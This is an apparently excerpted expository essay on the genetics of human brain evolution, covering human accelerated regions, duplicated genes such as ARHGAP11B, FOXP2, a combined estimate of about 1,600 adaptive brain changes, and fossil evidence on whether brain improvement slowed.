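Only some of the adaptive changes in the human lineage affected the brain, and geneticists look for them in two ways. Some test whether genes active in the brain changed faster than other genes. Others put a single genetic difference between humans and another species into a cell or an animal and observe the effect. The first approach led to a dispute between two laboratories at the University of Chicago.

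### Did brain genes evolve unusually fast?

Bruce Lahn's laboratory started the dispute in 2004 with *Accelerated evolution of nervous system genes in the origin of Homo sapiens*, by Dorus, Vallender and colleagues, which compared 214 genes with roles in the brain across humans, macaques, rats and mice. The proteins these genes encode had changed faster in primates than in rodents, and faster on the human line than on the macaque line. A control set of 95 genes that every cell needs showed no such acceleration. UChicago Medicine's *University of Chicago researchers discovered humans have "privileged" evolutionary lineage* (2004) quotes Lahn calling human evolution "a privileged process" and reports the group's estimate that thousands of mutations in thousands of genes may have contributed to the human brain.

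The thousands of mutations Lahn described occurred over "a few tens of millions of years" of evolution. Humans and macaques split 20 to 25 million years ago, so most of that period came before the split from chimpanzees. The figure would be harder to reconcile with an argument that depends on few changes if all the mutations had come after that split.

Chung-I Wu's laboratory reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Rate of Evolution in Brain-Expressed Genes in Humans and Other Primates*, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2006) sequenced 2,498 genes active in the macaque brain and compared 1,469 of them across humans, macaques and mice. They measured each lineage's Ka/Ks ratio, the rate of amino-acid changes relative to silent ones, and compared it with the average for 9,488 genes of all kinds.

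| Line | Brain genes | All genes | Brain genes as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.122 | 0.161 | 76% |
| Macaque | 0.113 | 0.150 | 75% |
| Mouse | 0.092 | 0.130 | 71% |

Brain genes had changed faster in primates than in mice, but so had genes in general, probably because selection is less efficient in primates' smaller populations. Lahn's control genes were few and slow to change, so they did not show the general trend.

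Wang and colleagues compared 1,668 brain genes in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Using one version of the chimpanzee genome, they found that human brain genes had changed at 73% of the genome-wide rate since the split from chimpanzees, not significantly less than in the other two species. Using another version, they found 62% for humans and 76% for chimpanzees, a significant difference. The two versions differed mainly in which very slow-changing genes they included. So the evidence that human brain genes slowed down is weak, but neither version shows that they sped up.

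A group at the University of Michigan came to the same view with 13,955 genes. Bakewell (2011), in *Genomic Patterns of Gene Evolution*, explains that Lahn's group had compared only 24 genes directly between humans and chimpanzees, and had picked them because they were already known to have changed faster in humans than in macaques. The Michigan group tried five definitions of a brain gene, which gave mostly different lists, and found no acceleration in humans with any of them, or in the 146 of Lahn's 214 genes that were in its data. The group added 7,315 random errors to the human sequence to match the errors in the draft chimpanzee genome.

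According to Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*, Wu's explanation is that proteins in a complex brain interact with many partners, and a mutation that disrupts any of those interactions does harm. Steve Dorus replied that the important changes may have come earlier in primate evolution. In *Study of Human Brain Evolution at the Genetic Level*, Vallender and Lahn (2010) acknowledged that one later study had supported their result and two had not, and suggested that the studies might have been answering different questions. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between primates and rodents, although Bakewell cites evidence that evolution may simply have slowed in rodents. It doesn't defend the claim about humans and chimpanzees.

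A modest number of important changes might still not show up in averages like these. If brain genes gained 5,000 amino-acid changes on the human line and 200 of them improved the brain, those would raise the average rate by only 4%, a smaller effect than the choice of chimpanzee genome had.

### Human accelerated regions

To find important changes in the rest of the genome, geneticists since 2006 have looked for DNA that hardly changed in other animals but changed quickly in humans. They align the genomes of many species, pick out stretches that are nearly identical in all the non-human ones, and test whether each has more human changes than expected from how slowly it changed in other species. Stretches that pass are called human accelerated regions, or HARs. Long conservation implies that a stretch does something useful, and rapid change suggests that its function may have shifted.

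The most extreme case, HAR1, is 118 bases long. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at only two of those bases, but humans and chimpanzees differ at 18. *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA* gives the expected number of human-chimpanzee differences as 0.27. Cells in the fetal neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, copy HAR1 into RNA. Vallender and Lahn thought it inconceivable that so many changes had no effect, but could not say what the effect was.

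A typical HAR changed less. According to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease*, the average HAR is 266 bases long and has 1.7 human changes per 100 bases, compared with 0.2 in chimpanzees. That comes to four or five changes per HAR in humans and about half a change in chimpanzees.

*Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, a 2026 review by Song, Greenberg and colleagues, reports that early searches found 3,171 HARs. A newer search that compared humans with 240 other mammals found 312, and another that used many more primate genomes found 1,674. The totals differ because each search used a different standard for what counts as conserved and what counts as fast.

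None of these totals is a count of adaptations, since some HARs may have changed quickly for reasons other than selection. All 18 changes in HAR1 replaced an A or a T with a C or a G. Biased gene conversion, which occurs when DNA is repaired during recombination, spreads C and G at the expense of A and T whether or not they are useful, and could have produced at least some of these changes. A region might also change quickly because it lost its function. Drift alone would have produced only about 0.6 changes per 100 bases, too few to easily explain the average HAR, but Vallender and Lahn doubted that the tests could reliably exclude loss of function. Changes within the same HAR also often have opposite effects on its activity, as if later ones had corrected earlier ones.

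The method also misses any human adaptation in the roughly 95% of the genome that was not already conserved. Another search picked out the 1,596 fastest-changing regions, whether or not they had been conserved. *Adaptive sequence divergence forged new neurodevelopmental enhancers in humans* attributes their rapid change to a burst of positive selection before the human and Neanderthal lines split. The search measured human change relative to the gorilla. Song and colleagues point out that a more distant species would have been a better standard, because 15% of the human genome is closer to the gorilla's than to the chimpanzee's.

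### What happens when researchers alter a HAR

About 96% of HARs lie outside protein-coding DNA, and nearly half may be enhancers, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity, sometimes from far away on the same chromosome. *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions* (Pal, Noble and colleagues, 2025) matched 1,590 HARs with 2,963 genes that they contact in both human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. These HARs therefore seem to have changed the activity of genes they already controlled more often than they gained control of new ones.

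Large screens find effects for only a minority of HARs. In one, researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete 409 HARs one at a time from neural stem cells, and 15 of the deletions changed how fast the cells multiplied. That count probably understates how many HARs matter, because a second enhancer can often compensate for a missing one, and a HAR might affect something other than cell division. But it may also overstate the effect of the human changes, because deleting an enhancer shows only that cells need it, and chimpanzee cells would need their version too.

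In February 2025 Yin Shen's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a study in *Nature* that compared human and chimpanzee versions of HARs. The researchers grew neurons from stem cells of both species and chose 20 HARs that appeared to be in contact with particular genes. They silenced each HAR without cutting it, then measured gene activity cell by cell. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*, one HAR lowers the activity of a gene called *NPAS3*, while another raises that of *PUM2* and helps stem cells keep their ability to become neurons. The researchers then rewrote individual bases in a third, HAR26, and linked one variant to higher activity of the gene *SOCS2* and more growth of neurites, the thin projections through which neurons connect.

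UCSF's own account goes further than the paper. In *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, Gadye writes that human neurons grew several neurites and chimpanzee neurons only one, and that chimpanzee neurons grew many more after researchers added human HARs. But the article's picture caption says "one or two" for the chimpanzee cells, and the paper's abstract links neurite growth to a single variant in human neurons. Gadye also writes that HARs make up "a big portion" of the 1% difference between the two genomes. But 3,171 HARs with four or five changes each contain about 14,000 changes, less than 0.1% of the 17.5 million on the human line. The experiment is good evidence that a very small change in a HAR can alter how a young neuron grows. It can't show whether the extra neurites survive in an adult brain or make it work better.

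### Genes that enlarge the pool of precursor cells

The neocortex grows from precursor cells that line fluid-filled spaces in the embryo's brain. At first, each precursor divides into two more precursors. Later, the divisions begin to produce neurons, either directly or through a second layer of precursors further out (Franchini 2021, *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*). Anything that adds precursors or delays the switch to making neurons tends to produce a larger cortex. Most of the best-tested human genetic changes act at this stage.

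One of them is in a HAR. HARE5 is an enhancer of *FZD8*, a gene that helps control growth in the embryonic brain. For *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (2025), researchers gave mice the human sequence, and also swapped the human and chimpanzee versions in cells from each species. The human version expanded the precursors' capacity to make neurons, and the mice's brains grew about 6.5% larger than normal. Song and colleagues count this among only a handful of cases in which anyone has firmly tied a human change in noncoding DNA to a visible effect, more than 20 years after the first human genome was sequenced.

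Copied genes have given clearer results. Song and colleagues put the number of gene duplications in humans at about 100, of which about ten are active, intact and present in everyone examined. One is *ARHGAP11B*, which arose as a partial copy of an older gene after the human line split from the chimpanzee line. In 2015 researchers in Dresden switched it on in the brains of mouse embryos. The outer precursors multiplied, and the normally smooth cortex began to fold in some mice. In 2020 a German and Japanese team put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains, and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex.

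The Dresden group also traced the copy's ability to a single base change, from C to G, that made cells cut the gene's RNA in a new place. This removed 55 bases and gave the protein a different ending. When the researchers reversed the change, the gene no longer multiplied precursors. So one copying accident and one altered base were enough to produce an effect visible to the naked eye.

*NOTCH2NL* is a family of partial copies of *NOTCH2*, a gene that keeps precursors from maturing. Two groups reported on it in 2018. One added a *NOTCH2NL* gene to human precursors, which then divided for longer and eventually produced more neurons. The other deleted the genes from human stem cells and grew the cells into organoids, pea-sized clumps of developing brain tissue. The organoids matured early and stayed smaller. The deletion is strong evidence because it shows that human cells depend on these genes,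 whereas a human gene added to a mouse might have an effect only because the mouse lacks the genes that normally work with it.

A third family, the *SRGAP2* copies, acts later. These genes slow the maturing of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, and increase the number of contact points on them. Slow maturing may be as important as size, since human neurons keep developing into a person's twenties. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes experiments in which human neurons kept their slow pace even after researchers transplanted them into rodent brains. The cause therefore seems to lie largely within the cells, but its genetic basis is still unclear.

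### FOXP2 and NOVA1

*FOXP2* is the gene most often connected with language. People with one damaged copy have trouble coordinating the mouth movements that speech requires. The protein it encodes is almost the same in all mammals, but two of its amino acids have changed in humans since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

In 2009 researchers in Leipzig edited both changes into mice. The pups' ultrasonic calls were slightly different, and neurons in a part of the brain involved in learning movements had longer dendrites and adjusted their connections more readily. A later study found no clear difference in the calls of adult mice. Neanderthals had the same two changes, so they can't explain any trait unique to modern humans.

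Song and colleagues note one hint of a more recent change near *FOXP2*. Most people outside Africa have some Neanderthal DNA, yet a long stretch of chromosome 7 around *FOXP2* has none, which suggests that selection removed it. But the stretch contains other genes, any of which could be responsible. A 2018 survey of more varied human genomes found no sign of a recent sweep at *FOXP2* itself.

*NOVA1* affects how neurons edit RNA before making proteins from it. Almost everyone alive has a version that differs by one amino acid from the one in Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group related to the Neanderthals. When researchers at Rockefeller University put the modern version into mice, the calls of both pups and courting males changed. This shows that the altered protein can affect circuits involved in vocal communication, but it isn't clear that the new calls are better, and mice have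 nothing resembling speech in which to test for an improvement.

### The changes specific to modern humans

Modern humans split from the line of the Neanderthals and Denisovans about 600,000 years ago. A widely used catalogue from 2014 listed 31,389 single-base changes that every living person appeared to share and these relatives lacked. *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* (Kuhlwilm and Boeckx, 2019) repeated the count with another Neanderthal genome and data from thousands more living people. Only 12,027 changes remained, mainly because some living people turned out to carry the older version of many of the others.

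Only 42 of the 12,027 changes alter an amino acid, in 36 genes. Another 1,952 lie in known regulatory elements. Because the list of fixed changes keeps shrinking as researchers sequence more people, Kuhlwilm and Boeckx also counted changes that more than 90% of people carry, and found about 136,000, including 647 amino-acid changes in 571 genes. Some of these genes work together in cell division or in neurons, but in a standard test no biological function was more common among the 571 than expected by chance. Most of the 12,027 changes are probably neutral, and researchers have worked out the effects of only a few.

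The best-studied cases involve cell division. Almost all modern humans share six amino-acid changes in three proteins that help separate chromosomes. In 2022 researchers in Dresden and Leipzig put the modern versions into mice and the older versions into human organoids. Three of the six changes, two in the protein KNL1 and one in KIF18A, made brain precursor cells spend longer in metaphase, the stage at which chromosomes line up before they separate, and make fewer mistakes in dividing up their chromosomes. Human organoids with the older versions had a shorter metaphase and more errors, like chimpanzee cells. Fewer errors might leave more healthy neurons, but nobody has shown that this made the adult brain larger or more capable.

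Kuhlwilm and Boeckx list the *KNL1* changes among the 42, under the gene's older name, *CASC5*. The 42 don't include the *NOVA1* change or the *KIF18A* change, which appears only in their longer list. Large databases include a handful of people with the old version of *NOVA1*. Nobody has reported these people's traits, so there is no evidence that they lack anything.

None of these recent changes can explain most of the growth of the human brain, since Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. *ARHGAP11B* and the *SRGAP2* copies arose before the human and Neanderthal lines split. If anything in the catalogue improved thinking, it probably did so by altering how the brain grows and how its neurons connect.

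### Can geneticists date the evolution of cognition?

Another approach uses genetic variants that still differ among living people. Ilan Libedinsky and colleagues looked up estimates of when thousands of variants associated with human traits in earlier studies arose. The ages clustered in two periods, one around 1.1 million years ago and a recent one that peaked about 55,000 years ago. Variants linked to the brain and cognition tended to be young, and some readers took this as evidence of a late surge in brain evolution.

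Hawks, in *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, argues that the recent peak requires no such explanation. Most new mutations soon vanish, so most variants in any population are young. Variants chosen without regard to any trait have an even higher recent peak than the trait-linked ones. Studies that link variants to traits detect common variants most easily, and these tend to be old. Selection also removes many variants that affect health before they can become old. Psychiatric variants may look younger only because researchers compare large groups of patients with healthy people, which helps them find rare variants. The result for the neocortex came from only 130 variants.

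Using this method to explain the human brain has a more basic problem. Vallender and Lahn point out that the changes that made the modern human brain must be ones that everyone shares. Variants that only some people carry can help explain why people differ from one another, but they explain little of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

### How large are the effects?

A few changes have large effects on anatomy. *ARHGAP11B* can make a monkey's cortex fold, and 17 changes with the effect of HARE5 in mice would triple the size of a brain if each added the same percentage. But these are among the easiest cases to find, because researchers test the most promising candidates first and their experiments can miss small effects. Song and colleagues think many adaptive changes probably have effects too small to detect easily. They leave open whether any particular human trait evolved through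 a few large changes or many small ones. They also warn that an effect may depend on the rest of the genome, so the same change could do more or less in a human than in a mouse.

There are almost no measurements of how these changes affected intelligence. Researchers can't compare people with and without a change that everyone has, so they rely on cells and animals. Mice with *ARHGAP11B* did better in some tests of flexible memory, and work on HAR123, another enhancer, links it to cognitive flexibility in mice. Nobody knows how to convert these effects on behaviour into a gain in human reasoning.

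The 2004 study included two genes, *ASPM* and *Microcephalin*, that leave a person with a very small brain when either is severely damaged. Both show signs of positive selection in the ancestors of humans, and Lahn's group later reported that newer variants of both were still spreading among living people. In 2007 a team that included Lahn found no association between these variants and intelligence test results in more than 2,000 people.

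## What total do these methods give for the brain?

These methods give a middle estimate of about 1,600 adaptive changes that made the human brain, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Geneticists have no direct count, so the estimate combines a theoretical limit on how many changes selection could have made in the time available, genetic evidence of how many it made across the whole body, and several kinds of evidence about what share concerned the brain.

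### The number of generations

Six million years at 25 years per generation makes 240,000 generations. Recent work supports both numbers. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Generation Length* (Allendorf and Ryman, 2026) gives the average age of parents when their children are born as 27 years for humans (23 for mothers and 31 for fathers) and just under 25 for chimpanzees.

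Many older studies assumed generations of 15 to 20 years, which also affected their dates. Geneticists often measure mutation rates per generation, so if generations were longer, the same DNA differences imply an older split. Allendorf and Ryman note that dates of 4 to 6 million years depend on assuming short generations, while using the measured ages of ape parents gives a split 7 or 8 million years ago, which agrees better with fossils. The number of generations changes less than the dates do, since 5 million years at 20 years per generation is 250,000 generations, and 7.5 million at 25 is 300,000.

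A cruder method doesn't use years. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* estimates 0.00473 changes per base on each line since the two stopped interbreeding. At one copying error per hundred million bases per generation, that many changes would take about 470,000 generations. This is probably too high, since earlier apes may have had a higher mutation rate, but it suggests that 240,000 is more likely too low than too high. A reasonable range is 200,000 to 350,000 generations.

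Adaptations that all people share must also have spread before human populations became isolated from one another. *What Genetics Can Tell Us about the Origins of the Modern Human Brain* uses the settlement of Australia 40,000 to 50,000 years ago as the latest date for this. That shortens the available time by only about 2,000 generations.

### Ceilings for the whole body

Dividing the number of generations by the minimum gap between substitutions gives a ceiling for each theory of the speed limit.

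| Theory | Generations per substitution | Ceiling at 200,000 generations | At 240,000 | At 350,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 300 | 670 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Nei and Felsenstein | 97 | 2,100 | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| Ewens | 20 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 17,500 |

The ceiling depends much more on the choice of theory than on the date of the split. None of these ceilings is firm. Matheson and colleagues give Haldane's cost per sweep as 20 to 30 times the population size, and using 20 instead of 30 raises his ceiling from 800 to 1,200. Using the diploid cost would halve the figures in the second row. Ewens's row assumes a 1% advantage, and at 0.1% his ceiling rises to about 100,000. So the theory can rule out tens of thousands of changes only if they were strongly favoured.

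### How many changes did selection make?

Counting from DNA means multiplying the roughly 25,000 amino-acid changes in the human line by the fraction that selection drove (α), so it doesn't require the number of generations. *Factors That Affect the Rates of Adaptive and Nonadaptive Evolution* (Soni and Eyre-Walker, 2022) puts α at 16%, using 16,344 genes and a method that allows for slightly harmful mutations. That gives about 4,000 adaptive protein changes. Enard and colleagues report that earlier estimates for humans ranged from 10% to 20%, which are the low and high cases used here.

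The number of amino-acid changes could be higher, about 39,000 if the average that Gayà-Vidal and Albà found holds for all genes.

Regulatory changes are harder to count. In wild mice, about 20% of adaptive substitutions were in protein-coding DNA, according to *Contributions of Protein-Coding and Regulatory Change to Adaptive Molecular Evolution*. That is about four adaptive changes elsewhere for each one in protein-coding DNA. The ratio may be lower in humans, whose smaller population makes weak selection less effective.

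The human evidence is divided. *Genetic Variants in Transcription Factor Binding Sites in Humans* cites an estimate of one adaptive substitution per 8,300 bases in the short stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins attach. At that rate, these stretches hold about 3,600 adaptive changes if they make up 1% of the genome, which is nearly as many as the proteins hold, and about 18,000 if they make up 5%. But *Selective Constraints in Experimentally Defined Primate Regulatory Regions* found no sign of adaptation in its sample. The low, middle and high cases therefore use zero, one and four regulatory changes for each protein change.

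These figures cover only single-base changes. Yoo and colleagues found that insertions, deletions and other gaps affect 5 to 15 times as many bases as single-base differences do. Much of the affected DNA is repetitive, and a single copying accident can add thousands of bases, so the number of extra adaptive events is probably small. Those events may still have had large effects, since *ARHGAP11B* and the *NOTCH2NL* genes arose from such accidents.

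### What share concerned the brain?

A change may affect the brain without selection having favoured it for that effect. The argument about AI depends on how many changes selection favoured because of their effect on the brain, but the evidence mostly concerns how many affect the brain at all.

One way to estimate the brain's share is to count how many genes under selection have a known role in the nervous system. Gayà-Vidal and Albà found seven genes with more than one kind of evidence for selection on the human line, and two of them (29%) work in neurons. Of their 198 genes that changed unusually fast in humans, five were classified as synapse genes, compared with one expected by chance. Those five are just 2.5% of the list, but synapse genes are only some of the genes that matter to the brain. They also compared 105 groups of genes by function and reported stronger signs of selection in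 two neural groups. This is weak evidence, because about five of 105 groups would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

Such lists can undercount because biologists label a gene by what they know about it. A gene that controls cell division may enlarge the brain without being labeled neural, and 712 genes with no recorded function showed stronger signs of selection than average. The lists can also overcount. For example, taxilin beta, one of the two neural genes among the seven, helps motor nerves regenerate, which may have nothing to do with thinking.

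Human accelerated regions give another estimate. About 1,590 of them contact genes in neural stem cells, which is half the number found in early searches (3,171). But contact doesn't show that the human changes had any effect, and the same gene may matter more in a limb or the heart. The CRISPR deletion screen gives a much lower share, 4%, but it measured only cell division.

*Robust inference of positive selection on regulatory sequences in the human brain* (Liu and Robinson-Rechavi, 2020) looked for selection on the DNA sites that bind CTCF, a protein that helps control gene activity. It used a model trained to predict from DNA sequence how tightly CTCF would bind, and inferred selection from the predicted changes in binding. Among 29 human tissues and cell types, those related to the brain had the highest proportion of binding sites under positive selection. This suggests that the brain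 received more than an even share of regulatory adaptation, at least for this one protein, but we can't tell from this result how much more.

The most generous method counts every gene active in the brain. Hey points out that brain tissue uses more genes than any other tissue, so an adaptive change in most genes will alter something there. By this standard the brain's share is well over half. But the liver also uses thousands of genes, and this method would count a gene active in both organs towards both, so the organs' shares add up to far more than 100%.

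Counting changes in active DNA can overstate the number of adaptations. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* counted 2.46 million human-specific changes in DNA that is accessible in the developing skeleton of the hand and foot. They make up about one in seven of all single-base changes on the human line, but only 12% of the 2.46 million lie in DNA specific to the hand and foot. By the same count, chimpanzees have 2.01 million changes of their own. Most changes on both lines are probably neutral.

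Adaptation to viruses puts a loose upper limit on the brain's share. Soni and Eyre-Walker cite an estimate that proteins which interact with viruses account for 30% of adaptive protein changes in humans and their close relatives, though they make up 13% of all protein sequence. If infection drove most of those changes, about 70% are left for the brain, skeleton, skin, digestion and reproduction together. A brain share of 20% seems a reasonable middle value, with 5% and 50% as the extremes. These figures are judgments, and 10% and 30% are equally defensible middle values.

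### The combined estimate

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid changes on the human line | 25,000 | 25,000 | 39,000 |
| Share that selection drove (α) | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Adaptive protein changes | 2,500 | 4,000 | 7,800 |
| Regulatory changes per protein change | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Adaptive changes, whole body | 2,500 | 8,000 | 39,000 |
| Brain's share | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Adaptive changes in the brain** | **125** | **1,600** | **19,500** |

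The estimate depends most on the brain's share. Changing that alone shifts the middle estimate to 400 or 4,000. Changing the figure for regulatory DNA gives 800 to 4,000, using the larger number of amino-acid changes gives 2,500, and varying α gives only 1,000 to 2,000. A better value of α would therefore do little to narrow the estimate, although geneticists have put great effort into measuring it.

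The low and high totals require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the total is more likely to be between about 300 and 6,400.

For the whole body, the middle case needs one substitution every 30 generations, which is faster than Haldane's speed limit but within Ewens's. The high case needs one every six generations, which Ewens's method allows in a population of 10,000 if the typical advantage is no more than about 0.4%.

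Even the high case takes little information to describe. Specifying one edit to an ape genome takes about 33 bits, mostly to identify which of 3 billion bases to change. The full list of edits would fit in 7 kilobytes in the middle case and 80 kilobytes in the high case, though it would be useless without the ape genome and a body to carry out the instructions.

These totals are numbers of DNA changes, not adaptations, and Hey stresses that changes in DNA and changes in traits don't match one to one. Lighter skin in West Eurasia took roughly ten changes. At that ratio, 1,600 changes would make 160 adaptations, but there is no particular reason to expect brain traits to follow it.

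Other published totals are broadly compatible, though they count different things. Hey suggests that considerable adaptive evolution shaped about 10% of human protein-coding genes, or "a couple of thousand", and that many thousands more useful mutations went undetected. This figure covers the whole body and relies on gene scans from 2003 to 2005, when the chimpanzee genome was still a rough draft. Chung-I Wu's total of 3,000 to 7,000 covers protein changes on both the human and chimpanzee lines. In *Two-step Process Filters Evolution of Genes of Human and Chimpanzee*, he suspected that some, and perhaps most, of these changes caused the most significant differences between the species, but his study didn't test this.

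### Genes that intelligence depends on

Discussions of human intelligence sometimes cite a larger number. *Our Fragile Intellect*, by the Stanford developmental biologist Gerald Crabtree, estimates that normal intellectual and emotional function needs 2,000 to 5,000 genes. Crabtree used this estimate to argue that human intelligence has probably declined over the past few thousand years, because new mutations can easily damage a trait that depends on so many genes.

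Crabtree's estimate starts with the X chromosome. Males have only one copy, so they have no second version of a damaged gene there to compensate. Mutations in about 215 of its 818 protein-coding genes, or about a quarter, can cause intellectual or emotional disability. Researchers had studied 86 of the 215 in detail, and counting only those gives about 10%. Applying the two percentages to all 19,586 protein-coding genes gives roughly 2,000 to 5,000 such genes. The calculation assumes that they are no more common on the X chromosome than elsewhere, and he offers some evidence for this.

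But a gene whose loss damages intelligence need not have changed when intelligence evolved. Crabtree's example is *Brm*, which helps control how cells pack their DNA. Small mutations in it cause intellectual disability, although related genes do similar work in many species. A chimpanzee presumably needs most of the same genes to think like a chimpanzee. A list of these genes would also miss adaptations that improved a gene people could lose without obvious harm, or that altered regulatory DNA.

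Crabtree compares the genes to links in a chain, since breaking any one of them causes a deficiency. This describes what happens when a gene fails, but it is little evidence of how many genes evolution had to change. He places the "optimization" of these genes between 50,000 and 500,000 years ago, a period of about 18,000 generations. If each of the 2,000 to 5,000 genes had needed even one new substitution, selection would have had to complete one every four to nine generations. At Haldane's rate, it could have completed only 60 in the whole period. Crabtree concludes that selection must have been extraordinarily strong, partly by adding up the selection needed for each gene separately. It is simpler to suppose that most of the genes already worked well.

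His figure is more useful as a check on the brain's share. The 2,000 to 5,000 genes that intelligence depends on are 10% to 25% of the total. If the 4,000 adaptive protein changes had fallen on genes at random, 400 to 1,000 would be in these genes. This range includes the 800 protein changes in the middle case, although genes active in the brain tend to change more slowly than average.

### Why polygenic change has no natural count

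In the earlier example of a polygenic trait, selection raised the frequency of each of 1,000 variants from 50% to 51%. If the trait is brain size, the average brain grows, and the changes behind that growth can be counted in four ways. There were no substitutions, because no variant fixed. There were 1,000 variants under selection and one resulting adaptation. The shifts also add up to the same total change in frequency as ten complete substitutions. All four counts are correct, and there is no biological reason to prefer one of them.

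Waiting until the variants fix doesn't help. If the version that enlarges the brain has an advantage of one in 100,000 at each site, Kimura's formula gives it a 55% chance of fixing in an effective population of 10,000. About 550 sites end up with that version, compared with 500 under drift alone, and nobody could identify which 50 were due to selection.

Estimates based on α would miss even these. The newer version enlarges the brain at about half of the sites, and the older version does at the other half. In the first group, selection raises the number of new versions that fix from 250 to 275, and in the second it lowers the number from 250 to 225. The total is still 500, as drift predicts, so α is zero even though the brain has grown.

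Weak selection can also bias estimates of α when all the useful variants are new. They spread so slowly that many are still circulating when geneticists take their sample, and the test counts them as neutral. Murga-Moreno, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *An efficient and robust ABC approach*, simulated a population in which about three-quarters of adaptive changes were weakly favoured. A standard version of the test put α at 20%, when the true value was 37%.

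Brain size is probably a polygenic trait, so this objection is serious. The estimate of 1,600 best captures changes that selection pushed steadily in one direction, and it may leave out much of the growth in brain size. For that growth, it makes more sense to ask how far the trait moved and how many sites could have contributed than to ask how many changes there were.

### Changes before the split

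The estimate also covers only the most recent part of the brain's history. *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* assumes 20 years per generation and puts 1.1 million generations between the split from macaques and the split from chimpanzees. The middle case implies one adaptive brain change every 150 generations, so the ancestors humans share with chimpanzees but not with macaques would have gained about 7,300, more than four times as many as the human line has gained since splitting from chimpanzees. Bruce Lahn's estimate of thousands of mutations over tens of millions of years is consistent with this total.

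Nervous systems are far older than the split. If animals with brains have existed for 100 million generations, as Worden assumed, the human line since the split accounts for about 0.24% of that time. The same rate over the whole period would give about 670,000 changes. The real number could be much higher, because for most of that time the ancestors of humans were small animals that probably had larger populations, and selection works more efficiently in larger populations. But many later changes must have replaced or modified earlier ones, so 670,000 is not the number of parts in a modern brain. Humans inherited neurons, synapses, the layered cortex and most of the machinery of learning from these ancestors, so the 1,600 changes since the split modified a brain that already worked.

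## Did intelligence become harder to evolve as brains improved?

Perhaps 1,600 adaptive changes turned an ape's brain into a human one, but that total doesn't show whether the later changes were harder to find than the earlier ones. The returns on selection are the gain in cognitive ability from each further unit of selection for it. If returns fell so sharply that each gain in intelligence took ten times as much selection as the one before, a machine that redesigned itself might soon lack the resources to improve further. If returns held roughly steady or rose, progress could continue or speed up.

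Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that these returns did not fall steeply in the human line, and gave four reasons. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Brains use a lot of energy, yet they grew as they became more efficient, so extra brain tissue must have become more valuable. One species pulled far ahead of all others, which should have had time to catch up if each improvement had been harder than the last. And mutations with too small an advantage don't spread, so evolution would have stopped if the gain from each one had kept shrinking.

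### How brains grew

The earliest members of the human line, about seven million years ago, had brains of around 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml late in the Stone Age. Most of this growth came after about two million years ago. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* re-examined 193 fossils and found only a very slow increase before then, to close to 500 ml.

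*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils spanning 3.2 million years. Brain volume rose by an average of 52% per million years, but almost all of the growth came in two periods, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little in the 800,000 years between them and has fallen slightly in the last 10,000 years.

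*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skull volumes, allowing for body mass and for uncertainty about how the species were related. It found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. If the overall trend had instead come from small-brained species dying out, we could learn little from it about how easily selection improved a brain.

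Researchers also dispute whether selection drove the growth at all. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested six models of change on 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. Steady selection in one direction fitted poorly. A random walk, the pattern that drift produces, best fitted the main change in braincase shape, and fluctuation around a constant value best fitted braincase size in the line leading to us. But that line had only six groups of skulls, and the method penalises complicated models, so the analysis could easily miss selection that came in bursts. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge this, and that they measured the outside of the skull rather than the inside.

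In *Evolving a Field*, Roseman and Auerbach (2026) calculated how far genetic drift alone could have moved brain size in two million years. Drift would produce growth as large as what actually occurred between once in 50 and once in 2,000 times, depending on how new mutations supply variation. Selection therefore probably played a part, although perhaps not steadily.

In Gingerich's series, growth stalled for 800,000 years but then resumed, and none of these studies shows a lasting slowdown before the last few tens of thousands of years. To that extent the fossils support Yudkowsky, but brain size is a poor measure of ability. If every doubling in size adds the same amount of ability, growth from 350 to 700 ml adds as much as growth from 700 to 1,400 ml, although the second doubling takes twice as much tissue. Brain volume could therefore have grown at an increasing rate while ability rose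 at a steady or falling rate.

Yudkowsky also thought that the record of tools and campfires looked roughly linear. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, report that different measures of stone tools changed differently over time. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose sharply at first and then levelled off. The number of steps in making a tool hardly changed until about 600,000 years ago, and then rose. So progress can appear to slow down or speed up depending on the measure. Better tools may also reflect accumulated knowledge as much as better brains.

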